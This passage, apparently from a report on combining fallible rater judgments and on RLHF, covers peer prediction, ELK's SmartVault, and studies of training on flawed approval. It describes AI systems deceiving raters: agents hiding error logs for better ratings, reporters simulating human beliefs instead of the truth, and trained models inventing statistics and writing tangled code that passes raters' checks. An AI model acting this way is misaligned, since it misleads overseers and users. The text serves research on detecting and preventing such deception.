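In step 3, a skilled rater can outweigh several less skilled ones. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and chooses A, two others are right 60% of the time and choose B, and A and B are equally common. The odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4 to 1, so the method gives A a probability of 80% although the majority chose B.

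It may seem odd that anyone can grade raters without knowing the answers, but their agreement rates contain the information. Write e = 2p − 1 for a rater's edge over guessing, which runs from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right). If three raters err independently, and equally often on either answer, and a₁₂ is the share of items on which raters 1 and 2 agree, then 2a₁₂ − 1 = e₁e₂. The other pairs work the same way, and therefore

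e₁² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1).

Suppose rater 1 agrees with each of the others on 58% of items, and the other two agree with each other on 52%. Then e₁² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so e₁ is either 0.8 or −0.8. Either rater 1 is right 90% of the time and the others 60%, or rater 1 is right 10% of the time and the others 40%. Both possibilities fit the votes equally well, but the second reverses the correct answers.

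The method needs raters who are mostly better than chance so that it can choose between the two accounts. Starting from the majority vote makes this choice automatically, and correctly as long as the majority is usually right. If the majority is wrong on most items, the method tends to settle on the reversed account. A careful rater then appears to be wrong most of the time, and the method counts that person's vote as evidence against the answer they chose.

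Shared errors cause a similar failure. Suppose raters 2 and 3 are still right only 60% of the time but have picked up the same habits and agree on 90% of items. The formula counts this agreement as evidence of accuracy, so it now estimates that each of them is right about 95% of the time. Its estimate for rater 1, who is actually right 90% of the time, is 59%.

### The surprisingly popular answer

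Dawid and Skene's method needs a long record for each rater. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a way to overrule a mistaken majority on a single question. Each respondent answers the question and predicts how others will answer. The method picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that received more votes than respondents predicted on average.

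Their main example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but most people say yes, probably because they know only that Philadelphia is a large historic city in the state. They also expect nearly everyone to agree with them. Those who say no mostly know about Harrisburg and expect to be in the minority. As a result, the average prediction for "yes" is higher than its actual share of the votes. McCoy said in an interview quoted by the trade publication RetailWire that a third of a group of MIT students answered correctly, while the predicted share was 23%. The method picks "no" because it got more votes than people predicted.

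Weighting votes by confidence would not have worked, because the two camps were about equally confident. Prelec and colleagues prove the general point with a model of ideal respondents, who know how the votes would split if "yes" were true and if "no" were true, and who treat their own opinion as one piece of evidence about which is true. They use the model to compare Philadelphia with Columbia, which is the capital of South Carolina. Before forming an opinion, respondents consider "yes" slightly more likely than "no" for Philadelphia (7 to 5) and less likely for Columbia (1 to 2).

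| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes if "yes" were true | 95% | 67% |
| Share voting yes if "no" were true | 67% | 17% |
| Actual share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters and of no voters | 67% and 83% | 67% and 83% |
| Average predicted share voting yes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence levels are identical for the two cities, but the right answers differ, so no rule that uses only votes and confidence can get both right. A rule that also uses respondents' predictions of the vote can. Respondents are unsure which answer is true, so they predict a vote split somewhere between the two possible ones, while the actual votes follow the split that goes with the true answer. The correct answer therefore always gets more votes than predicted.

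Real respondents fall short of this ideal, but the surprisingly popular method still helped. Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting, with reductions of 48% on state capitals and 14% on general knowledge. In the art study, professionals judged whether a work would sell for more than $30,000. They all knew that expensive works are rare, so majority voting counted this shared knowledge many times. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of judging correctly, while the majority had a 10% chance. The method corrected for this by accepting "expensive" when about 25% of the votes favoured it.

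However, some of the test questions were unusually favourable to the method. The questions on capitals always named the state's largest city, and the researchers chose the general-knowledge questions so that the majority answer among earlier respondents was wrong for about half of them. The method would have fewer errors to correct on ordinary questions, where majorities are right more often.

The method assumes that someone in the pool has evidence for the truth and that respondents can roughly predict how others will vote. Prelec and colleagues note that misleading or incomplete evidence can still lead to a wrong answer, and when no rater has any evidence, the predictions add nothing. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) notes that the method also assumes respondents do not answer strategically. A respondent who wants an answer to win could predict a low vote for it, making its real share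 look surprising. The method is harder to apply to rankings, which are common in preference data. According to *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021), a direct extension would ask each person to predict how votes will spread over every possible ranking, of which there are 24 for four answers and 362,880 for nine.

### Peer prediction

Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging dishonest predictions with a payment rule called the Bayesian truth serum. It is a form of peer prediction, a family of schemes that pay people for honest answers that nobody can check. Each person's pay depends on how their answer relates to other people's answers.

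Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models, in work presented at the machine learning conference ICLR. Their idea is that a person who knows more can predict the answers of a person who knows less, but not the other way round. In slides for a talk, Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with a question from a 1982 American college entrance test. A circle of radius 1 rolls around a circle of radius 3, and the question is how many turns it makes before it is back where it began. Most people say three. The correct answer is four, and somebody who has worked this out can easily guess that others will say three, whereas people who say three have no reason to expect four. (The people who set the question got it wrong as well.)

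To score the answers, they use a separate language model as a predictor. It estimates the probability of Bob's answer by itself, and again after reading Alice's answer. Alice's score is

ln P(Bob's answer | Alice's answer) − ln P(Bob's answer),

added up over all the participants in Bob's place and over all predictors. If the probability of Bob's answer rises from 20% to 50% when the predictor sees Alice's, she gains ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92. If it falls to 10%, she loses about 0.69. The predictor doesn't have to judge whether anyone is right.

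Under this rule honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that if everyone else is honest, no participant expects to gain by lying. The proof assumes that all participants and predictors start with the same beliefs about which answers are likely and how they correlate. A second theorem instead assumes a large and varied pool whose members' beliefs differ only within limits. Neither theorem covers participants who collude. According to the slides, Alice also earns nothing for reporting something that nobody else has any trace of, because it doesn't help to predict anyone else's answers.

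For the training experiment, four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, answered questions from a set of 37,079 in 85 fields, including mathematics, medicine and law. One copy was told to deceive. The predictor was SmolLM-135M, about one sixtieth the size. The researchers first trained a copy of the larger model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score, using the answer keys only to measure results. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than asking a judge model to rate the answers directly, even when the judge had seven billion parameters.

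Three of the four participants in that experiment were honest, so it shows that a very weak model can pick up the truth from a mostly honest pool. Pools with more deceptive participants are a harder test. With a 7-billion-parameter predictor, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once two of the four participants were deceptive. A 360-million-parameter predictor still scored honest answers higher with two deceptive participants, but gave conflicting results with three.

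The smaller predictor's advantage fits a wider pattern. Model judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction worked across size gaps of more than 100 times. Qiu and colleagues explain that a strong predictor can work out most answers on its own, so Alice's answer changes its estimates little. A weak predictor has to rely on her, so her honesty makes more difference to how well it predicts.

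Honesty differs from correctness, though, and the scores were a poor guide to whether any one answer was correct. The correlation between score and correctness was at best 0.19, with a predictor of half a billion parameters, and fell to −0.04 with three billion and −0.16 with seven billion. The researchers note that correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, and that the figure rises to 0.50 when they average scores and accuracy within each subject. This could explain a small correlation, but not a negative one. The results also vary widely by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, the category that would include a rater's mistaken date. Language models played every part in these experiments. The slides suggest adding paid people to the pool, but the researchers didn't try it.

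### Differences of taste and the Borda count

All these methods assume that there is a correct answer to find. Where raters differ in taste, consensus is the standard rather than evidence of a fact, and the developer has to decide how to combine their preferences. Ordinary reward model training makes this decision implicitly. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that it ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, provided that the data cover all pairs of answers equally and the reward model can learn any set of scores. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to another answer.

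Suppose ten raters rank three answers to the question of which season is best. Six rank summer first, then spring, then winter. The other four dislike heat and rank spring first, then winter, then summer. A majority of 6 to 4 prefers summer to each alternative. Summer's Borda count, the average share of raters who prefer it to each alternative, is therefore 0.6. Spring's is 0.7, the average of 0.4 against summer and 1.0 against winter. The Bradley–Terry loss described earlier is lowest when spring scores about 0.31 higher than summer, so a policy trained on this reward would learn to say spring.

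If winter is removed from the data, summer leads by 0.41 with the same ten people. The winner can therefore depend on which other answers the developer included. Raters can also exploit the rule. If the six who like summer falsely rank winter above spring, spring's count falls to 0.4 and summer wins. Such results are well known in voting theory, and Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that raters have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

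Choosing spring may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last. Other cases are more harmful because the Borda count ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants whose raters are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from poorer families, so the assistant learns to leave it out. If 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from a mention of the grant and 20% gain twenty, the average user gains 3.2 units, yet 80% prefer the answer without it.

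Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are, because a choice looks the same whether the chooser cares a little or a lot. The ranking from pooled comparisons does match the ranking by average benefit under favourable conditions, for instance when raters' views vary in the same way for every answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues also acknowledge that counting how strongly people care could let a small group with extreme preferences dominate.

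Their partial remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. A wide range marks answers on which people or criteria conflict. They trained it on Anthropic-HH, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They then tested it on prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help, comparing a harmful answer with a safe one for each. An ordinary reward model trained on the same data preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. The new model did so 13% of the time when it scored each answer near the bottom of its range, but it was about two points less accurate on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

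### Random errors and systematic errors

When each comparison has only one rater, the pooling happens inside the reward model. Whether errors cancel there is a well-known point of disagreement in AI safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, lists rater error as number 20 among his reasons. He writes that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the model that best predicts their ratings must also predict the errors and give high scores to the situations that cause them. He expects a powerful system that maximised such ratings to be fatal.

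Neural networks can tolerate a great deal of bad data. Networks trained to read handwritten digits still did well with twenty random labels for every correct one, provided the correct label stayed slightly more common than any wrong one. With ten digits, about two of the twenty random labels are right by chance, so an image of a 7 is labeled 7 about 3 times in 21, and each wrong digit about 2 times in 21. The correct label is still the most common, and the network learns it. If ratings behave the same way, flawed ratings should reduce performance only slightly.

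The digit experiments satisfied this condition because their errors were random. Suppose people also misread a certain style of 7 as a 1 more often than not. The most common label for images in that style is then wrong, the network learns to answer 1, and further examples only make it more certain. The same holds for comparisons. If raters choose the better answer 60% of the time because they sometimes click carelessly, the reward gap is 0.41 in favour of that answer, and a policy trained on the reward still moves towards it. The gap is just as large in favour of the worse answer if raters choose that one 60% of the time because it is more fluent.

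An error is random in this sense if nothing the model can see about an item predicts it, and systematic if something does, such as length, fluency or a popular misconception. The tolerance for noisy labels therefore addresses worries about careless raters but not Yudkowsky's argument, which is about predictable errors. The dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* discusses how much harm those errors do, which Yudkowsky's argument doesn't settle.

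One speaker asks why a slightly wrong reward model would be catastrophic, when it would seem to lose value only where it is wrong. The other answers that ratings are close to what people want in many situations but very far from it in some, and that an approximation is safe only if it is roughly right in every situation the system might reach. For example, queues might take up 95% of a day at a theme park but only 30% of the memory, so a rating given afterwards would be a poor measure of how the day felt.

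The first speaker also describes how training can gradually teach a system to mislead in ways that raters miss, because raters reward misleading outputs that fool them and penalise those they catch. Having people score a fixed set of descriptions instead would not solve the problem, since the system would learn to exploit the reward model trained on those scores.

The speakers disagree about whether enough data could solve this. The first suggests that a trillion varied examples of happy situations might specify the concept of happiness in every respect that matters. The second agrees that an AI could form a humanlike concept of happiness, but expects training on ratings to aim the system at the rating process instead of at happiness.

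How far a policy exploits errors also depends on the strength of the penalty for drifting from its starting point. Stiennon and colleagues could tell when they had weakened the penalty too much, because raters began to like the summaries less. That signal works when the reward model mispredicts what raters prefer, but if the raters themselves are mistaken, their approval can keep rising while the answers get worse.

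## Facts that raters cannot check

Raters can keep approving worse and worse answers only if they cannot tell which answers are better. A question is checkable if the rater pool can answer it correctly with the time, skill and information it has. A question can be uncheckable for several reasons, and the reason determines what a developer can do about it.

### Why a question may be out of reach

Raters often lack the skill or time to check an answer. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give the example of an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture. Every line is on the page, but a rater who cannot follow the argument cannot tell whether it is correct. The misdated history answer was easier to check, since any of the raters could have looked up the date with more time. Longer deadlines or better-qualified raters make such questions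 checkable, up to the limit of what the best available expert can do. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, illustrate the situation beyond that limit by imagining a hunter-gatherer judging the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs.

The evidence may also exist but be hidden from the raters. In an early OpenAI experiment that Lang and Forré recount, raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand that had to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball, and raters who thought it was holding the ball rated it well. They were skilled enough to judge the grasp and would only have needed to see it from the side.

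Raters cannot check some facts because the evidence no longer exists. There is a true answer to what a particular Roman shopkeeper ate for breakfast on a given day in 50 BC, but presumably no trace of it survives, so no expert or instrument can recover it. Evidence is also lost when a program deletes its log files before anyone has read them.

Finally, there are questions that no finite procedure settles. The standard example is whether a computer program, once started, will ever stop. If it does stop, anyone who waits long enough will see it. If it doesn't, no amount of waiting proves that it won't stop later. People can prove the answer for many programs, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no single method gives the right answer for all of them. (Many other problems have a method that works but takes an impractical amount of computing, and computer scientists sort these into complexity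 classes.)

An AI system may know the answer to a question that its raters cannot check. A model that is better at mathematics than its raters may recognise the flaw in the proof, and the program that deleted the log may still have a copy of its contents. Getting the model to report what it knows could therefore help when raters lack the skill to check an answer or when the evidence is hidden from them. It would not help with the shopkeeper's breakfast, because the model does not know the answer either.

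### The argument from f and g

The answer that raters settle on matches the true answer for questions they can check, but may differ from it for questions they cannot.

Suppose a developer gives a policy a reward of 1 when its answer matches the raters' and 0 when it does not. Compare a policy that always gives the true answer f(q) with one that always gives the raters' answer g(q). Both get 1 on questions the raters get right, but only the second gets 1 on questions they get wrong, so the truthful policy can never score higher. With 10,000 checkable questions, all of which the raters get right, and 100 difficult ones, of which they get 30 wrong, the truthful policy scores 10,070 and the rater-matching one 10,100. If the developer drops the 100 difficult questions, both score 10,000.

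This holds for any reward computed from rater reports, however elaborate, because the reward can depend on the truth only through those reports, and outside C the reports point to g. If some way of combining the reports recovers the truth, as the surprisingly popular method sometimes can, then the pool was able to answer the question, so the question belongs in C.

Many other policies also fit the training data equally well. With only 20 yes-or-no questions outside C, there are 2²⁰ possible sets of answers, or just over a million, and every one is compatible with a perfect score on C. Which set the policy adopts depends on how it generalises, and so on the design of the network, its earlier training and the learning algorithm. Adding more checkable questions may influence which set it adopts but does not determine it.

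So the argument does not show that a policy will learn to give the answers raters believe. Giving true answers might be the more natural rule, because it doesn't require predicting people's mistakes. But a language model trained on an enormous amount of human writing may already be able to predict those mistakes well. Experiments in which a weak model supervises a stronger one measure what happens in particular cases.

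Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* illustrates the problem with an imaginary conversation. A questioner asks a language model whether it is now completely honest. The model calculates what the person is most likely to believe and answers yes. The delighted questioner then asks for a superintelligent insight, and the model replies that the questioner's outgroup causes all problems.

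The argument covers only rewards computed from rater reports, so it doesn't apply if a developer also uses other information. Some answers have consequences that raters can check later. If a model says a bridge is safe and the bridge collapses, raters need no expertise to see that the answer was wrong. A developer can also examine how the model computes its answers.

### The SmartVault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explored that second option in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses to make its predictions but does not report. Their running example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building in which an AI system protects a diamond by operating many sensors and mechanical devices.

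The system contains a predictor, a model that takes the camera's view and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. Raters judge these predicted videos, another model learns to predict their judgments, and the system searches for the actions with the highest predicted rating. Most action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so raters go by the video. If a sequence lets a thief swap the diamond for a convincing fake, or makes the camera show a false picture, the video looks as good as it would if the system had stopped the thief.

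However, a predictor that correctly expects the camera to show a diamond after the theft must somehow represent the theft. The developers therefore add a "reporter", a component that reads the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. They train it on scenarios simple enough for raters to be sure what happened, including some with clumsy tampering.

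Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation into an answer. For example, the predictor might represent what is at each point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as being "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The translator finds where the diamond is and picks the matching description. The human simulator uses only the action sequence and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

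In the notation above, the human simulator computes g, and the direct translator computes f to the extent that the predictor has the facts right. Every training scenario is in C, so both reporters get a perfect score. When the thief leaves a perfect fake, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is there. Any errors in the training answers give the simulator a higher score than the translator, because the simulator reproduces them and the translator loses points for correct answers.

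### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" tries to describe a case in which the method could produce a reporter that gives plainly wrong answers even though the predictor has the right information. The case must be plausible but needn't be likely. They chose this severe test because they want methods that still work on systems far more capable than their designers.

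The builder first tries to improve the data by having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the raters, and then report what really happened. If the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses, the operator might exploit one that a rater watching the video doesn't think of. A reporter that simulates this rater would give a wrong answer in training. But the breaker can propose a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred. This reporter passes every test that a human operator can devise, and fails when the AI system uses a physical effect that no human understands.

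The builder could next have AI assistants teach people the missing science, using methods such as debate or iterated amplification. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods work. The breaker replies that training such assistants may take far more computation than training the predictor, because explaining a pattern can be much harder than finding it. With a realistic amount of computation, the reporter could still simulate the best-informed person available and fail on whatever that person doesn't understand.

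A more speculative proposal would search directly for the world model that makes people's predictions as accurate as possible, and have people adopt it. But the best model may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber, and then people could predict the video perfectly and still not know how to answer the question. Each of these proposals makes C larger and the raters' answer g better informed, but the human simulator can improve along with the raters.

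The builder therefore turns to penalties on how the reporter works, in the hope of making the simulator more expensive than the translator.

| Penalise a reporter for | Why this might favour the translator | The breaker's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Being complex | It doesn't need a complete model of human reasoning | With a very large predictor, translating may be more complex than simulating a person |
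| Using a lot of computation | It can reuse work the predictor has already done | The training questions may be easy enough to simulate cheaply |
| Relying on the predicted video | The diamond's fate is settled before the video shows it | It may be clear what people will believe before it is clear what will happen |
| Working with many predictors | Its dictionary fits only one | The simulator can check which predictor it has and give nonsense answers for the rest |
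| Inconsistency between scenarios | The simulator reports tampering only where people could see it | A reporter could keep its false answers consistent |

Christiano and colleagues were most hopeful about limiting computation. The counterexample to this approach depends on the training questions being easy, and they could not rule out a cleverly designed dataset that would give the translator a lasting advantage. They expected significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or in understanding why the problem is hard.

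The Alignment Research Center then held a contest. In one round, it evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 for proposals from eight of them. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict, since a simulator's answers follow from the video alone. Its *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample of a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the video, so its answers vary a great deal but are no more truthful than a simulator's.

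*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) described the problem as unsolved, and no generally accepted solution seems to have appeared as of 2026. Researchers have made progress on narrower versions. Lang and Forré cite work that found patterns inside language models that can show whether a statement is true even when the model's output is false, though researchers disagree about how to interpret these patterns. None of this work has produced a method that works in every worst case the breaker can imagine. This is only limited evidence against the practical methods, because a method can fail in an imagined worst case and still work on most real systems.

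### When raters see only part of what happened

The SmartVault is a thought experiment about future systems, but raters already judge work they only partly see. For example, a person who gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up has usually not seen the web pages the chatbot read. Lang and colleagues worked out mathematically what RLHF rewards in such cases.

Let G(s) be the true value of a sequence of events s. The rater sees only an observation o(s), such as a log file, and forms a belief B(s′ | o) about how likely each possible sequence s′ is to have produced it. The rater then compares observations by the value they expect, following the Bradley–Terry model. Ordinary RLHF ignores the difference between what happened and what the rater saw, so it learns the apparent value

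G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) · G(s′),

where the sum runs over all sequences s′. With enough training, the policy maximises this apparent value instead of the true one.

The overestimation error of a sequence is the amount by which its apparent value exceeds its true value, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which its true value exceeds its apparent value, or zero if it doesn't. A policy shows deceptive inflation, compared with some reference policy, if its average overestimation error and average apparent value are both higher. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and average true value are both lower, which means it gives up true value to make a better impression. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who uses a whole hour's meeting to go through last week's work in detail, which leaves the supervisor better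 informed but leaves no time to plan what to do next.

Their main theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. It concerns a policy that is best by apparent value but not by true value, and compares it with one that is best by true value but not by apparent value. The RLHF policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. On average,

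apparent value − true value = overestimation error − underestimation error.

The RLHF policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best policy, so its gap between the two is larger. That gap equals overestimation minus underestimation, so overestimation must be higher or underestimation lower under the RLHF policy.

In their example, an AI agent has installed the drivers for a graphics card. It can then stop, install CUDA (software for running calculations on the card) with normal logging, or install CUDA with a setting that hides error messages. Raters see only the log. Success is worth 11, stopping 1 and a failed installation −4. A failure with the error hidden is worth −4 − r, where r is a penalty for hiding it, so with r = 1 it is worth −5.

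A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping. If raters who see that log assign probability p to a hidden failure, they value the log at −5p + 1 · (1 − p) = 1 − 6p. They value a failure that appears in the log at −4, so hiding it earns a higher rating whenever 1 − 6p > −4, or p < 5/6. For any penalty r, the threshold is 5/(5 + r). The table shows two cases. In case A, the installation works half the time and raters put p at 50%. In case B, it works 10% of the time and raters put p at 90%.

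| What the agent does next | True value, case A | Apparent value, case A | True value, case B | Apparent value, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In case A, RLHF selects the policy that hides errors, because hiding them gets better ratings. This is deceptive inflation, and it doesn't require the agent to intend to deceive. In case B, the best choice is to stop, but suspicious raters take a short log as a sign of a hidden failure. RLHF therefore selects an installation that will probably fail and leaves the errors visible, which is overjustification.

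More suspicious raters would solve the problem in case A, where any p above 5/6 makes honest logging the best-rated choice. In case B, no level of suspicion works, because RLHF selects hiding when p is below 5/6 and the hopeless installation when p is above it. Lang and colleagues prove that apparent and true value coincide if raters know exactly how the policy behaves and reason perfectly about probabilities, but they call this unrealistic. A rater who knew that much could judge the policy without seeing any log.

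These are tiny examples with simulated raters. In this one, the learned policies switched from hiding to logging exactly where the formula predicts, which confirms the calculation but doesn't show how often real agents face such a situation.

### Modelling what raters believe

A developer who knows what raters believe when they see a log may be able to correct for the raters' mistakes, but Lang and colleagues found that this works only partly. Even with unlimited comparisons and an exact description of the raters' beliefs, some differences in true value may not affect the ratings. They call these differences the ambiguity.

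A successful installation, for example, leaves the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. Raters who consider both equally likely rate the log at the average of the two values. An average of 11 fits a true value of 11 for each, but it also fits −89 for the honest success and 111 for the success with error messages off. A system that learned the second pair would reward the agent for switching them off. In four tests where ordinary RLHF did not choose the best policy, a version corrected for the raters' beliefs found it three times, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of these successes to luck. They also proved that where there is no such ambiguity, small errors in the description of the raters' beliefs cause only small errors in the learned values.

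Nobody forms beliefs about every detail of a computer's state, so Lang and Forré proposed a model in which raters think in terms of features, such as whether code is valid or has a security flaw. In their model, each feature has a fixed value to the raters, who score what they see by adding up the values of the features they believe are present. The developer has to know which features raters believe are present in each item and which are actually present.

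The ambiguity disappears when the true features of everything the policy could do can be written as a weighted sum of the features that raters believed they saw. If nothing is known in advance about the raters' values, it disappears only under this condition. Advance knowledge of those values can replace some of the data. In one example, knowing that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree makes three rated stories as informative as four.

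Suppose raters score several code samples and miss a security flaw in one of them. If they never notice a flaw in any sample, the scores contain no information about how much they dislike flaws, and a reward that favours flawed code fits the data as well as one that penalises it. But suppose they notice the flaw in another sample and score it −8, while they score the sample with the missed flaw 2 because they take it for ordinary valid code. The difference shows that a flaw lowers their score by 10 points, so the developer can correct the 2 to −8 without persuading the raters that they made a mistake.

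This is consistent with the argument from f and g, because the developer is using more than the raters' reports. The correction depends on knowing that the second sample has a flaw, which the raters could not check. Lang and Forré suggest getting such facts from the internal representations of a very capable AI model. They also suggest imitating the raters' beliefs with the same model, perhaps by instructing it to think like a typical rater or by using an earlier, less capable version. They describe the imitation as the most speculative part and did not test any of the proposal. Raters would not have to catch every flaw, but they would have to sometimes notice each kind of flaw that can occur.

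### Negligent falsehoods and credibility

A developer who cannot train a model to tell the truth about everything can still require honesty, a lower standard. Evans and colleagues distinguish truthfulness, which means saying only what is true, from honesty, which means saying only what one believes. They prefer to hold AI systems to truthfulness, partly because it is hard to tell what an AI system believes. They also worry that an honesty standard would favour systems that come to believe whatever is advantageous to say.

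Because perfect truthfulness is impossible in practice, Evans and colleagues propose penalising only "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as "unacceptably likely to be false". A chatbot that says a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck would be at fault, but one that repeats a well-supported scientific claim that later turns out to be wrong presumably would not. Certification bodies would test systems before release, adjudicators would rule on disputed statements afterwards, and the required standard could rise as systems improve. Evans and colleagues chose to judge statements rather than the resulting harm because harm is difficult to trace and some victims never learn that they were deceived.

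The alignment researcher Joe Collman objects that such a standard measures credibility instead of truth. Adjudicators can penalise only the falsehoods they recognise, so the easiest way to comply is to say what they find credible. On questions they can check, credible answers are also true, and the standard would deal with the broken mirror example. On other questions, a system may be penalised for an implausible truth but not for a plausible falsehood. Evans and colleagues partly allow for this by including the term "negligent suspected falsehood" in their definitions. They also warn that every mechanism for judging truth will make errors and that political interests could capture it. Collman thinks the name should reflect the difference between the goal and its measurable substitute, and would call such systems credible rather than truthful.

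He also doubts that fewer negligent falsehoods would mean less deception. A system that gains from misleading people can do so without saying anything false, just as a chess program forbidden to give checkmate with its queen will still beat nearly everyone by other means. If a patient wrongly believes that drowsiness is a medicine's only risk, a system designed to sell the medicine can mislead them by truthfully saying that it rarely causes drowsiness. Even "I don't know" can mislead when people expect the system to have the answer, because they may conclude that the question is harder than it is.

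Collman's greater worry is that certification would make people trust such systems more, and so leave them more exposed to any deception the standard doesn't cover. He suggests that anyone who introduces a standard should show users, in harmless settings, how a system that meets it can still mislead them.

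## Experiments that train models on fallible raters

Experiments can show whether training on approval produces answers that seem correct more often than they are. In most of these experiments, researchers choose a task with known answers and keep the answers out of the training. The reward comes from raters who don't have the answers and often lack the time or information to work them out, or from a model standing in for those raters. Before and after training, the researchers compare how often raters approve of answers from the model being trained with how often those answers are right. Without the known answers, they couldn't tell a truthful policy from one that has learned the raters' mistakes.

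Approval and accuracy can match even when raters judge badly, because

approval − accuracy = share of answers wrongly accepted − share of answers wrongly rejected.

Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, and raters accept 30 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. Approval and accuracy are both 50%, but the raters misjudged 40 answers. Careful researchers therefore also report the raters' error rate (40% here) and the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that raters accept (20 of 50, or 40%).

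### Reading questions and programs under time limits

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment of this kind. In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice in writing. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Three to five readers with no time limit had settled the right answers. In the second task, the model wrote programs to solve problems from APPS, a benchmark with an average of 34 tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

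The reading task had two versions, each with its own reward model. One reward model was trained on people's judgments of such arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. The researchers had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated how raters had checked programs in a pilot study. Those raters had run two or three simple tests on each program, so the policy earned its reward whenever a program passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This crude reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between raters (0.63).

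Real people then judged outputs for 250 questions per task from the models before and after training, without knowing which model had written each one. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For the programs, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes per question and could run their own tests. Raters in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts.

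| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

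Correctness hardly changed, and with the Chatbot Arena reward it fell by 1.8 points. After training on the first reward, raters on the reading task were wrong more than half the time, even with the passage in front of them. The raters had not put in less effort. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

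The researchers also trained models on the true answers. Correctness rose, and raters accepted far fewer wrong answers than they did after training on the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the effect.

The trained models made their wrong answers harder to catch in several ways. On a question about open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong answer with invented economic statistics, which the rater gave as a reason for agreeing. The starting model also made up evidence, but this evidence was sometimes irrelevant. Unlike the trained model, the starting model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other.

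The trained model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students could not easily follow them and had to rely on tests. The programs also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that students looked for first. One program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but it was clearly laid out and raters could easily find the error.

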